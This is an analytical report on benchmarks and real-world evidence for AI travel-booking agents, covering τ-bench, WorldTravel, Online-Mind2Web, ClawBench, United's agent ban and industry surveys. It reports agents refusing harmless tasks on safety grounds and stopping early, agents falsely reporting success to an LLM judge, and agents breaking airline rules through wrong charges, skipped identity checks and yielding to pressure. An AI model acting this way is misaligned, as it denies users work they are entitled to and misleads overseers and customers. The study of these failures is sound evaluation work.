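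The test also leaves out the case where a payment goes through but its confirmation times out. On a live booking system, an agent that repeats the payment could then charge the customer twice. In the test's code, a call that ends in a fault never runs, so an agent can safely try again. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle an unreliable booking system.

### Agents that are almost always confident

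After each task, the agent reread its full conversation and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models cannot see the internal probabilities that other methods need. The rating comes too late to prevent a wrong cancellation, but it could help staff decide which bookings to check.

Calibration on the airline tasks rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, one of the clearest improvements in the study. But an agent could improve by a similar amount just by succeeding more often, without learning anything about its own limits. If it always reported 90% confidence, it would score 0.31 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.89 at GPT-5.5's.

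Three of the four Google models in the table have a calibration score within about one point of their accuracy, as expected if they almost always report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues describe all the agents as severely overconfident on the airline tasks, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models.

Discrimination is more useful for deciding which bookings to check. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the Princeton study, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.57 and GPT-5.5 0.72. The researchers also tested accepting only an agent's most confident results. For most models, this worked no better on the airline tasks than choosing results at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

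Overall reliability on the airline tasks rose from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5. More than 80% of that gain came from the Brier score, which also rises with accuracy when an agent is always confident. Overall consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.84, while robustness fell from 0.98 to 0.97. The "moderate" gains that the researchers report for the airline tasks may therefore include less progress in reliability than the overall score suggests. On GAIA, they found hardly any gain.

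### Wrong charges and refunds

For the safety metrics, GPT-4o checked the full transcript of each conversation for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check or giving in to a customer's pressure. This can reveal violations that the final database doesn't show.

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models. Newer models broke the rules much less often. Judging by their compliance scores, Claude 3 Haiku broke them in 50 of 78 conversations and GPT-5.5 in 5 of 78.

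The severity of the violations improved less. The study weights low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1. The average was 0.7 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.6 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's few violations were still somewhat worse than medium. That average is very uncertain because it comes from only five conversations. It also depends on GPT-4o's judgement, which the researchers say they have not yet validated against human reviewers.

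### What 26 tasks can measure

The standard error of an accuracy score shows how far it would typically be from the true rate because of chance. For an agent with an accuracy of 83% over five runs of 26 tasks, treating all 130 runs as independent gives

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 130) = 3.3 points.

Repeating a task provides less new information than trying a different one. If every run of a task had the same result, there would be only 26 independent results, and the standard error would be 7.4 points. The actual standard error is between that figure and the one for fully independent runs, depending on how consistent the agent is.

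Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores imply that it solved 19 tasks every time, failed three every time and had mixed results on four. Its standard error is therefore about 7 points, close to the upper extreme. If the tasks are a sample of similar airline requests, its 80.8% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The study's results clearly separate the newest agents from Claude 3 Haiku but can't show which of the three most accurate agents in the table is best.

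Consistency scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.2's score of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash. This also weakens the claim that consistency has hardly improved, because chance could hide a real gain of several points. More runs would help measure how consistent an agent is on these tasks, but finding out how it handles other requests would require more tasks.

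### Whether better models will solve the problem

One objection to the study is that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary, because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. A model that is always right is also consistent, and its confidence scores are accurate if they are always 100%.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect models but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests. As long as agents still fail some tasks, equally accurate agents can differ in how predictable their failures are.

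The comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5.2 gives this reply some support, since the more accurate agent had mixed results on more tasks. The predictability results on the airline tasks support it less, because much of the improvement could have come from accuracy alone.

Even a perfect score on this test would not show that the objection holds in practice. An agent that solved all 26 tasks in every run could still fail on up to about 11% of similar requests, at 95% confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 tasks with no failures.

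## Travel tasks on web pages and live sites

GPT-5.2 produced a workable city itinerary for 32.7% of requests when its tools returned text, but for only 19.3% when they returned screenshots of web pages. Live websites add log-ins, fees that appear late in the process, and defences against bots. In the original study of ClawBench, a test of orders and bookings on real sites, no model completed more than 4 of the 13 travel tasks. The sites themselves caused some of those failures, and nobody can repeat such a test exactly.

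### The same trips as text and as screenshots

*WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper from the ICML conference, has 150 travel requests, 30 each for Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. Agents use eight tools to look up attractions, restaurants, hotels and routes. The tools draw on more than 2,000 pages that imitate booking sites, guides and menus. GPT-5.2 wrote the pages from real prices and opening hours, and people reviewed them. Details about one museum may appear on several pages, as on the real web.

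Each task has 10 to 23 constraints. The hard constraints concern time. A visit must start at an available entry time, fall within opening hours, last long enough, and leave time for travel and queues. The soft constraints concern getting the total cost and hotel right. The feasibility rate is the share of tasks whose plan meets every hard constraint.

The researchers blocked entry times until there was often only one possible itinerary. For example, a museum visit at 10:30 pushes lunch past noon and shortens the afternoon. Most real travellers have more flexible schedules, so the low scores partly reflect deliberately tight tasks. Still, five people with graduate-level education had a feasibility rate of 77.9% on a sample of 30 tasks.

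| Model | Feasible plans, text | Feasible plans, screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.7% | 8.0% |
| Doubao-1.8-Pro | 8.7% | 4.0% |

GPT-5.1 fell from 25 successful tasks to 4, and from third place to joint fifth among the seven models tested on both versions. So a ranking based on tidy records can be wrong for agents that have to look at pages. The drop may be smaller for agents that can also read a page's underlying text, as many web agents do.

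Wang and colleagues gave the models a complete list of the relevant times and limits for the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 11 of the 30 with or without the list, so its main problem in the text version was planning rather than finding information.

Averaged over the models, the feasibility rate fell from 36.3% for tasks with six or seven hard constraints to 18.3% with eight or nine and 3.4% with ten or eleven. If the only cause were the compounding seen in TravelPlanner, a rate of 36.3% at six or seven constraints would imply about 19% at ten or eleven. Longer plans seem to be harder for some other reason too, perhaps because each fixed time restricts the others.

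All these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The pages are also static, so although an agent has to notice that a tour is already sold out, no tour sells out during a run.

### Why 90% on one live test became 30% on another

By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates of around 90% on WebVoyager, a test on 15 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) then tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. People checked every result. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56%. The other four agents completed 28% to 31%.

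Part of the reason was that WebVoyager's tasks, many of them generated by a language model, tended to be easy. The researchers built a simple agent that only searched Google and opened one result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

WebVoyager's grading was also too lenient. Its LLM judge read the agent's final message, so an agent that falsely reported success could pass. Xue and colleagues developed WebJudge, which ignores this message. It lists the task's requirements, picks out the important screenshots and compares the two. Its verdicts match human verdicts about 86% of the time.

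Operator's most common mistake was using the wrong filter or sort order or leaving one out, which made up 58% of its errors. It had particular trouble with numbers and dates, so on a travel site it could search for the wrong week.

Reported scores have since risen to 97%, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, which tracks published results. The highest scores come from companies that tested their own agents with their own judges. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

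| Agent | Graded by people | Graded by WebJudge | Graded by the company's own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | – | – | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 92.8% |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | – |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | – |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | – |

The choice of grader can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use beat Claude 4.5 by 14 points when people graded the runs and lost by two when WebJudge graded them. Independent results are also scarcer than they were. The best of 22 runs in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in 2025 scored 42.3%. According to a notice on Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* page, the team has since paused updates to work on measuring reliability.

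Even an accurate score of 97% would be little evidence that an agent can book a trip. Most of the tasks involve finding something, not buying it. WebJudge's instructions allow a pass when a correct search returns no results. That is fair for testing whether an agent can use a search form, but it means an agent can pass without finding a flight. The researchers also left out sites with strong protection against bots. They report results by difficulty, not by subject, so there are no separate scores for flights and hotels.

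### ClawBench: as far as the payment button

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks across 144 live sites. Each task ends in a purchase, booking, application or similar submission. The agent gets a made-up identity, a working email address, a fake credit card and 30 minutes.

To avoid placing real orders, the researchers first completed every task by hand and recorded the request that would make it final. During a test, the agent works on the real site until it sends that request, which a program saves and blocks before it reaches the site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges the agent's run by comparing it with the human one.

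| Model | All 153 tasks | Travel tasks passed, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0 |

Thirteen tasks are too few to rank the models on travel. In a second breakdown in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash have two passes each. The failures are more informative than the pass counts. The car-rental site Sixt identified agents as bots and blocked them. On Airbnb, Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed 1,204 actions in a loop until its time ran out.

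The researchers examined 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures across all subjects. Eight involved anti-bot defences, seven ended just before the final submission, and five got stuck at a log-in or sign-up page. Only four involved choosing the wrong product. An agent can therefore understand a request and still not complete it.

GPT-5.4 scored 6.5% on ClawBench, while OpenAI reported 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, but the two figures measure different things. In at least half of its ClawBench runs, GPT-5.4 sent no web requests, and it ended 85 of the 153 runs itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low number of actions to stopping early, and they mention that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. The score mostly shows that this model, in this software, often did not start, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would have handled the pages.

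Some of the passes are uncertain too. The eight models passed 215 runs, but the program blocked a final request in only 111 runs. At least 104 passes therefore depended on the judge's reading of the run, with no final request to confirm them. The rules allow some of these passes, for instance when a site requires a phone number that the agent doesn't have.

A second, stricter version of the test, described on TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard, has 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. To pass, the agent has to send the right kind of final request, and the judge has to approve its contents. In results that TIGER-Lab published in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 44.6% under a lenient rule, which passes a request unless something in it contradicts the instructions. The same runs scored 24.6% under a strict rule that fails anything ambiguous. For example, a final request containing little more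 than a shopping-cart number would pass under the lenient rule but fail under the strict one.

### How live sites differ from a sandbox

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tests websites instead of agents, checking whether a site gives an agent enough information to decide on a purchase. The resort in the table below comes from that paper. The fare and session examples are illustrations, because neither Online-Mind2Web nor ClawBench has a failure category for them.

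| Difference | Example | In a typical sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Fares change | A $412 flight costs $468 on the payment page | The price stays the same throughout |
| Rooms and tickets sell out | Someone buys the last 14:00 museum ticket while the agent plans lunch | Availability never changes |
| Fees appear late | A resort's page gives a nightly rate but no tax | The database has the full price |
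| Sessions expire | GLM-5 took a median of 29 minutes per ClawBench task, so a 20-minute hold on a seat would lapse | The agent can return to any result |
| Sources conflict | A museum opens at 09:00, but visitors report half an hour at security | Each place has one correct record |
| Sites require a log-in | A site sends a code to the traveller's phone | The agent has access from the start |
| Sites block automation | A page asks the visitor to prove they are human | The tools accept any valid call |

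Cached data, as in TravelBench, leaves out the changes over time too.

Charges that appear late in booking are hard for an agent with a budget to handle. The resort's page listed a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but did not mention tax, so an agent couldn't tell whether a three-night stay was affordable. A US rule in force since May 2025 requires advertised prices for short-term lodging to include such charges, but sites can add government taxes later, as long as the customer sees them before agreeing to pay. A page can therefore follow the rule without showing the full price. In this case, the resort's cancellation terms were clear enough for an agent to reject the offer anyway.

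The problem is common. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues could establish the full cost at only 18 of 330 online stores, although they gathered enough evidence to rank just 115.

They also checked whether automated visitors could read a site's home page. One visitor was a simple program that identified itself as a bot, and the other was an automated browser that did not hide the fact. Neither could read the home page at 43% of the 35 travel sites, compared with 19% of all 555 sites. The sites belong to clients of two payment companies, so they are not a random sample. The test programs also never tried to get past a block, and an agent in the traveller's own browser may get further. (Some airlines also ban agents in their terms of use.)

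An agent can be easy to detect even if it doesn't identify itself as one. In ClawBench, agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 for people, and the agents' mouse pointers did not move across the page.

### A fare that changes before payment

Suppose a traveller wants a return flight from Toronto to Vancouver and lets an agent spend up to $450 in total. The agent finds one for $412, logs in and enters the passenger's details. Six minutes later, the payment page shows $468.

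An agent that remembered the $412 price and booked without checking it again would get full marks in a sandbox with fixed prices, but on the live site it would put the traveller $18 over the limit.

A dependable agent compares the limit with the total on the payment page, not with the price from its search. If the total exceeds the limit, the agent should not pay. It should first find out what changed, because the site may have added insurance or a seat the traveller never requested, which the agent can remove. If the fare itself has risen, the agent should search again, since another flight may now be cheaper. It should then report the old price, the new price and the best alternative to the traveller, who alone can raise the limit.

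If the new total were $431, the agent could pay and mention the increase afterwards, provided the flight and refund terms were still the same. It should also save a copy of the payment page, which may be the traveller's only evidence in a dispute. If the page freezes after the agent pays, the agent should check whether the booking went through before trying again.

ClawBench's rules would penalise part of this behaviour. They tell the agent not to ask for confirmation, and an agent fails if it doesn't press the payment button when the task requires payment. This makes sense in a test of whether agents can finish a task, but it gives the same mark to an agent that gets lost and one that stops because the price is too high.

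A sandbox could test whether an agent responds correctly to a fare increase more easily than a live site can. If the fare always rose after the tenth tool call, every agent would face the same increase, and researchers could repeat the test.

### The case against live tests

Live tests go out of date quickly. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset, 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. They plan to replace broken tasks in their own benchmark with new ones of similar difficulty. This will keep the benchmark usable, but scores from different years will come from different tasks. The location of the computer's IP address can also affect scores, according to *WebCanvas* (2024), an earlier live benchmark.

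One remedy is to use only questions whose answers stay the same, as *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does for its 374 everyday tasks. The best agent solved 35% of them and people solved 69%. But requiring stable answers excludes tonight's room rates and tomorrow's fares, which are much of the reason to test travel agents on live sites. It also doesn't prevent technical problems. One agent system failed to run on about 12% of the tasks because it was unstable.

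Another objection is that a score from a live site combines the agent's failures with the site's. ClawBench counts a task as failed if the agent doesn't pass a site's bot check. On 68 of its 153 tasks, all eight models failed, and the scores don't show how many of those tasks the sites would have let any agent finish. People completed all of them, in a median time of under five minutes, but the sites had less reason to treat them as bots. Though the traveller has no booking either way, the cause matters to a developer, who can improve the agent's planning but may need the site's permission for the agent to use it.

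Finally, researchers can't buy hundreds of flights and cancel them. ClawBench's blocking program is a good way to test agents up to the payment button, but it can't show whether an agent would notice a missing confirmation or pay twice. The benchmark also excludes tasks that require identity documents or a code sent to a phone, so its travel tasks are probably easier to complete than many real bookings.

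Cost also limits live tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost an average of $7.51 per ClawBench task, or about $1,150 for one attempt at each. Measuring pass^5 would take at least five attempts per task and cost over $5,700 for this model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge their budget restricted repeated trials. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* also mentions privacy and legal constraints, and offers detailed past results to researchers who can't run the whole test.

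TIGER-Lab reports that two runs of the same model on the newer ClawBench tasks score within two points of each other. Its example for checking this is an agent that passed 3 of 129 tasks, which is weak evidence about agents that succeed more often. The project publishes video, screenshots and web traffic from its runs, so other researchers can still regrade an old run after the site has changed.

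## Travel agents in commercial use

In commercial use, a travel-planning agent can fail before it starts planning. In July 2026, ChatGPT denied having access to travel apps that testers had already connected, and in November United Airlines banned customers' AI agents from booking its flights. Benchmarks miss both problems because they give every agent working tools and permission to use them. Many other accounts of how commercial agents perform come from companies with products or services to sell.

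### Connected apps that ChatGPT overlooked

Booking.com, Expedia and Viator, which sells tours and activities, all have apps inside ChatGPT. Such apps can show a company's own results and prices, with a booking button. *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning*, from the travel publication Skift, describes a trial by its staff. A traveller first has to connect an app, and the chatbot then has to detect that the app is available and select it.

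ChatGPT repeatedly failed at the second step. For each of the three connected apps, it first replied that it could not use the app, then used it after more prompting. Claude, which calls these apps "connectors", found and used travel apps with little trouble.

These results are better evidence than a company's description of its own product, because the testers used the real services and do not sell either chatbot. But Skift calls them a snapshot, and an update to either chatbot could change them.

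ChatGPT can search the web or suggest hotels from memory, so it can give a complete-looking answer without opening a travel app. A traveller who doesn't know what the app can do might not notice. A travel benchmark can't show this failure because its tools are the only source of travel data, and the agent's instructions usually describe them. An agent in TREK that ignored the flight search would have no flights to put in its plan.

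If an agent uses the right app for 70% of requests and succeeds on 80% of those, it completes 56% of all requests through the app (0.7 × 0.8). The agent would still score 80% on a benchmark that supplies the tools. Researchers could measure how often it chooses the right app without a reminder by connecting several apps, most of them irrelevant.

### United's ban on customers' agents

In *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), a statement from 11 November, United Airlines says it is restricting unauthorised personal AI agents, both on its own platforms and when they reach it through travel agencies and aggregators, which collect offers from many sellers. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, describes this as the first such move by a US airline. The ban concerns agents that work for the traveller, and CBS News' *United Airlines bans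 AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples of agents people use for shopping.

United also changed its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. An older version, United Airlines' *Contract of Carriage Document* (2025), does not define an AI agent. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new wording, which prohibits using an AI agent to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else. The definition covers software that acts even semi-autonomously to search for, book or manage United's products, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Schlappig points out that the broad wording could also affect tools that search for seats available with frequent-flyer miles.

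Southern (2026) adds in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that agents need United's written permission and that AI services may not base their answers on its data, though search engines may still index its public pages. Cross (2026), a less established source, reports in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* that the airline can cancel any reservation that breaks the rule.

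Human approval is the usual safeguard for an agent that makes occasional mistakes. But an agent that finds a fare, shows it to the traveller and pays only after the traveller clearly approves would still break United's terms.

United Airlines gives security and legal reasons for the ban. Customers who share their passwords with an agent may expose personal information, and the agent may buy something or redeem miles by mistake. At check-in, federal rules require a person to confirm that their bags contain nothing forbidden, such as explosives. That rule is a good reason to keep agents away from check-in, but it does not explain a ban on buying tickets.

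United may also have commercial reasons for the ban. In Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026), the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt argues that the airline does not want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, or the cost of a surge in automated flight searches. United's statement has no figures on unwanted purchases, so the ban is not evidence that agents often make them. Concern about passwords extends beyond airlines. Smalley's *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (2026) reports that Bank of America had warned its customers a week earlier never to share their login details with agents.

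This ban doesn't affect the kind of agent simulated in τ-bench, which works for the airline's own customer service. TravelPlanner, TREK and COMPASS simulate an agent that works for the traveller and can search every airline in the database. Their scores are still informative about planning, but a real agent may not have that access.

The ban can make a live-booking test reward the wrong behaviour. ClawBench penalises agents that stop before payment, but on United's site, an agent without permission should stop, explain the rule and let the traveller book the flight or choose another airline. If the agent completes the booking, United could later cancel the ticket.

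Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of Travelport, says that some airlines have begun limiting traffic from AI services but expects the limits to be temporary (Mills, 2026, *Seeking Value*). Travelport connects airlines and hotels to travel agencies and hopes to sell services to agencies whose customers shop through AI assistants, so Jordan has an interest in the limits being lifted.

### Lola and Booking.com's tests

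*Lola Is Booking.com's New AI Travel Agent* (Dent, 2026) reported Lola's arrival on 29 September. Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. An agent run by a booking company should have fewer access problems than a general chatbot, at least for the company's own listings. It would presumably need United's permission to sell a United ticket.

Booking.com has described how it evaluates agents such as its AI Trip Planner, which recommends hotels and answers questions about properties and cancellation rules. ZenML's *AI Agent Evaluation Framework for Travel and Accommodation Platform* (2026) summarises that account. The summary doesn't mention Lola, which makes bookings and so may need different tests.

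The main measure is task completion. An LLM judge reads the whole conversation, with a list of the tasks the agent should handle and the rules it has to follow. The judge identifies what the traveller asked for and marks each task as done or not done. For one conversation,

task completion = tasks completed / tasks requested.

If a traveller asks for a hotel with parking, its cancellation policy and a cheaper alternative, and the agent provides only the first two, the score is 2/3. Unlike TravelPlanner's final pass rate, this score gives partial credit. It also depends on the judge identifying every request. If the judge missed the request for a cheaper alternative, the same conversation would score 100%.

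Other checks cover what the agent did during the conversation. The last column gives examples of mistakes that each check could miss on its own.

| Check | How it works | Possible blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tool calls | A program compares each call with the tool's required fields and formats | A correctly formatted search for the wrong week |
| Right tools | A program compares the tools used with an expected list | Misreading the results of the right tool |
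| Right details | An LLM judge checks the values entered, such as Paris in France or in Texas | A detail the traveller never gave |
| Consistency | The agent handles reworded versions of the same request | The same wrong answer every time |

The second check is close to what the ChatGPT trial needed, since it flags when the agent does not use an expected tool. It also tests whether the agent declines requests that no tool can handle. But Booking.com can apply it only to its own agents, not to ChatGPT's choice between Booking.com and Expedia.

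Booking.com's experiments also suggest that unclear tool names can lead an agent to neglect a tool. Vague or obscure names significantly reduced both task completion and correct tool use, while clear names that described the tool's purpose improved both. It is unknown whether tool names contributed to ChatGPT's behaviour.

Before deploying an agent, Booking.com compares it with simpler systems, such as a single prompt or a fixed sequence of prompts. The agent has to perform better without costing too much or taking too long. The company also considers how many people a change would affect, because a 1% improvement for a million users probably matters more than a 20% improvement for 500. If those percentages are shares of users, the first helps 10,000 people and the second helps 100. Similarly, a 1% failure rate looks excellent on a benchmark but would mean 10,000 failures in a million bookings.

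According to ZenML, task completion is a suitable measure partly because it "typically proxies business impact well", but the summary includes no figures to show that it predicts business impact. The summary is reasonable, though second-hand, evidence of what Booking.com tests, but it provides no evidence of how well the company's agents perform.

### Purchases and disruptions

Travelport and its partners have completed a live flight purchase with AI, using the airlines' existing distribution and payment systems, according to PhocusWire's *United Airlines News*. This shows that such a purchase is possible, but one success is weak evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as 5%. Companies are also more likely to announce a purchase that worked than one that failed. In the same week, PhocusWire summarised travel executives' comments to investors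 about personal AI assistants as "Big prospects, few bookings".

Jordan told Mills that delays and rerouted flights are the hardest part of looking after a trip with AI. Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant, an IT company that works with Travelport, gave the example of a cancelled flight with 200 passengers. Some passengers need new flights and others need partial refunds, possibly in several currencies and under different countries' laws.

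τ-bench tests some of the same skills, but with one customer at a time and no competition for seats. If 200 people need rebooking at once, an agent that finds a good alternative for one passenger may be taking the last seat from another.

Palanivelu also said that old travel software contains "business rules that were never written down". τ-bench gives the agent a written policy, so its scores don't measure how well an agent handles rules that exist only in the software. These comments come from people who know the industry, but Cognizant, which sells related services, presented the interview series. The comments are useful for deciding what to test, but they are weak evidence of how often agents fail.

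### Surveys and their sponsors

Greetwell, a travel concierge company, surveyed travellers about AI and found that 55% of those who had used it for trips had received at least one bad recommendation. KVIA's *Survey* (2026) gives the breakdown, in which people could choose more than one problem:

| Problem | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Wrong prices, hours or other details | 27% |
| Fully booked or unavailable | 21% |
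| Unsuitable for the request | 17% |
| A place, tour or activity that did not exist | 16% |
| A permanently closed business | 10% |

The 16% is a share of people, not of recommendations. If each person had received 20 independent recommendations, an error rate of about 0.9% per recommendation would produce it. With five recommendations each, the rate would have to be about 3.4%. The figures also don't distinguish between chatbots that answered from memory and agents that searched live data.

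Respondents relied on their own memory and judgement, and the figures include no comparison with guidebooks or search engines, which also list closed restaurants. Greetwell is a concierge company, so it benefits if travellers distrust AI. Still, the two most common complaints concern details and availability, which often change on real trips but stay fixed in most sandboxes. This is a reason to test agents on changing data, although the survey does not measure how often they get it wrong.

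The survey is also weak evidence about trust in automated booking. Of all respondents, 34% had used AI only to research or plan a trip, and 14% had also used it to book one. KVIA attributes the difference to a lack of trust, but some people may have used an assistant that couldn't make bookings, or preferred to book on an airline's own site to collect loyalty points.

Mindtrip's *New research reveals travelers are two years ahead of the travel industry* is more optimistic. Mindtrip, which sells AI trip-planning software, produced the survey with the travel companies Sabre, Sojern and MMGY Travel Intelligence. It found that 54% of travellers had planned travel with AI and 75% intended to. The first figure almost matches Greetwell's 53%, although the two sponsors have opposite interests. Deloitte's 2026 research, which KVIA also mentions, puts the use of AI for travel at 25%, so the result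 probably depends heavily on the question and on who was asked.

### Comparing scores with what happened to bookings

None of this evidence links an agent's benchmark score to its completed bookings, complaints, refunds or transfers to staff. Trip.com's test of two trip-planning models on its users comes closest, but two models are too few to show how closely scores and results are related.

A travel company would normally have the records for a better study:

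| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completed bookings | Whether the agent reaches a confirmed reservation | A booking for the wrong week also counts |
| Changes soon after booking | Wrong dates, names or cities | Travellers also change their minds |
| Refunds and disputed payments | Wrong charges | Airlines also refund cancelled flights |
| Complaints | Problems that customers noticed | Some customers never notice or complain |
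| Transfers to staff | Requests the agent could not handle | An agent that never asks for help looks best |
| Fares at search and at payment | Whether the agent caught a price increase | It reveals only one kind of error |

The company would have to assign customers to agents at random. Otherwise, an agent that handled mostly weekend hotel stays could look more reliable than one that handled trips through three countries. The company would also need many bookings, because serious errors should be fairly rare. It would take about 3,800 bookings per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 3%. That is feasible for a large company, given that Trip.com's test covered more than 500,000 plans.

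The small number of agents is a bigger obstacle. The correlation between benchmark scores and real results would have to be above 0.88 with five agents, or above 0.63 with ten, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Few companies are likely to let ten agents handle real customers' money, especially if some scored badly in tests.

A company with only one agent, such as Booking.com, could begin with a smaller study. It could check whether conversations with low task-completion scores led to more complaints or corrected bookings than those with high scores. Thousands of conversations would provide enough data. This would test whether the scores from the company's own judge identify bad service, but not whether scores on a public benchmark such as TREK can predict which agent will provide it.
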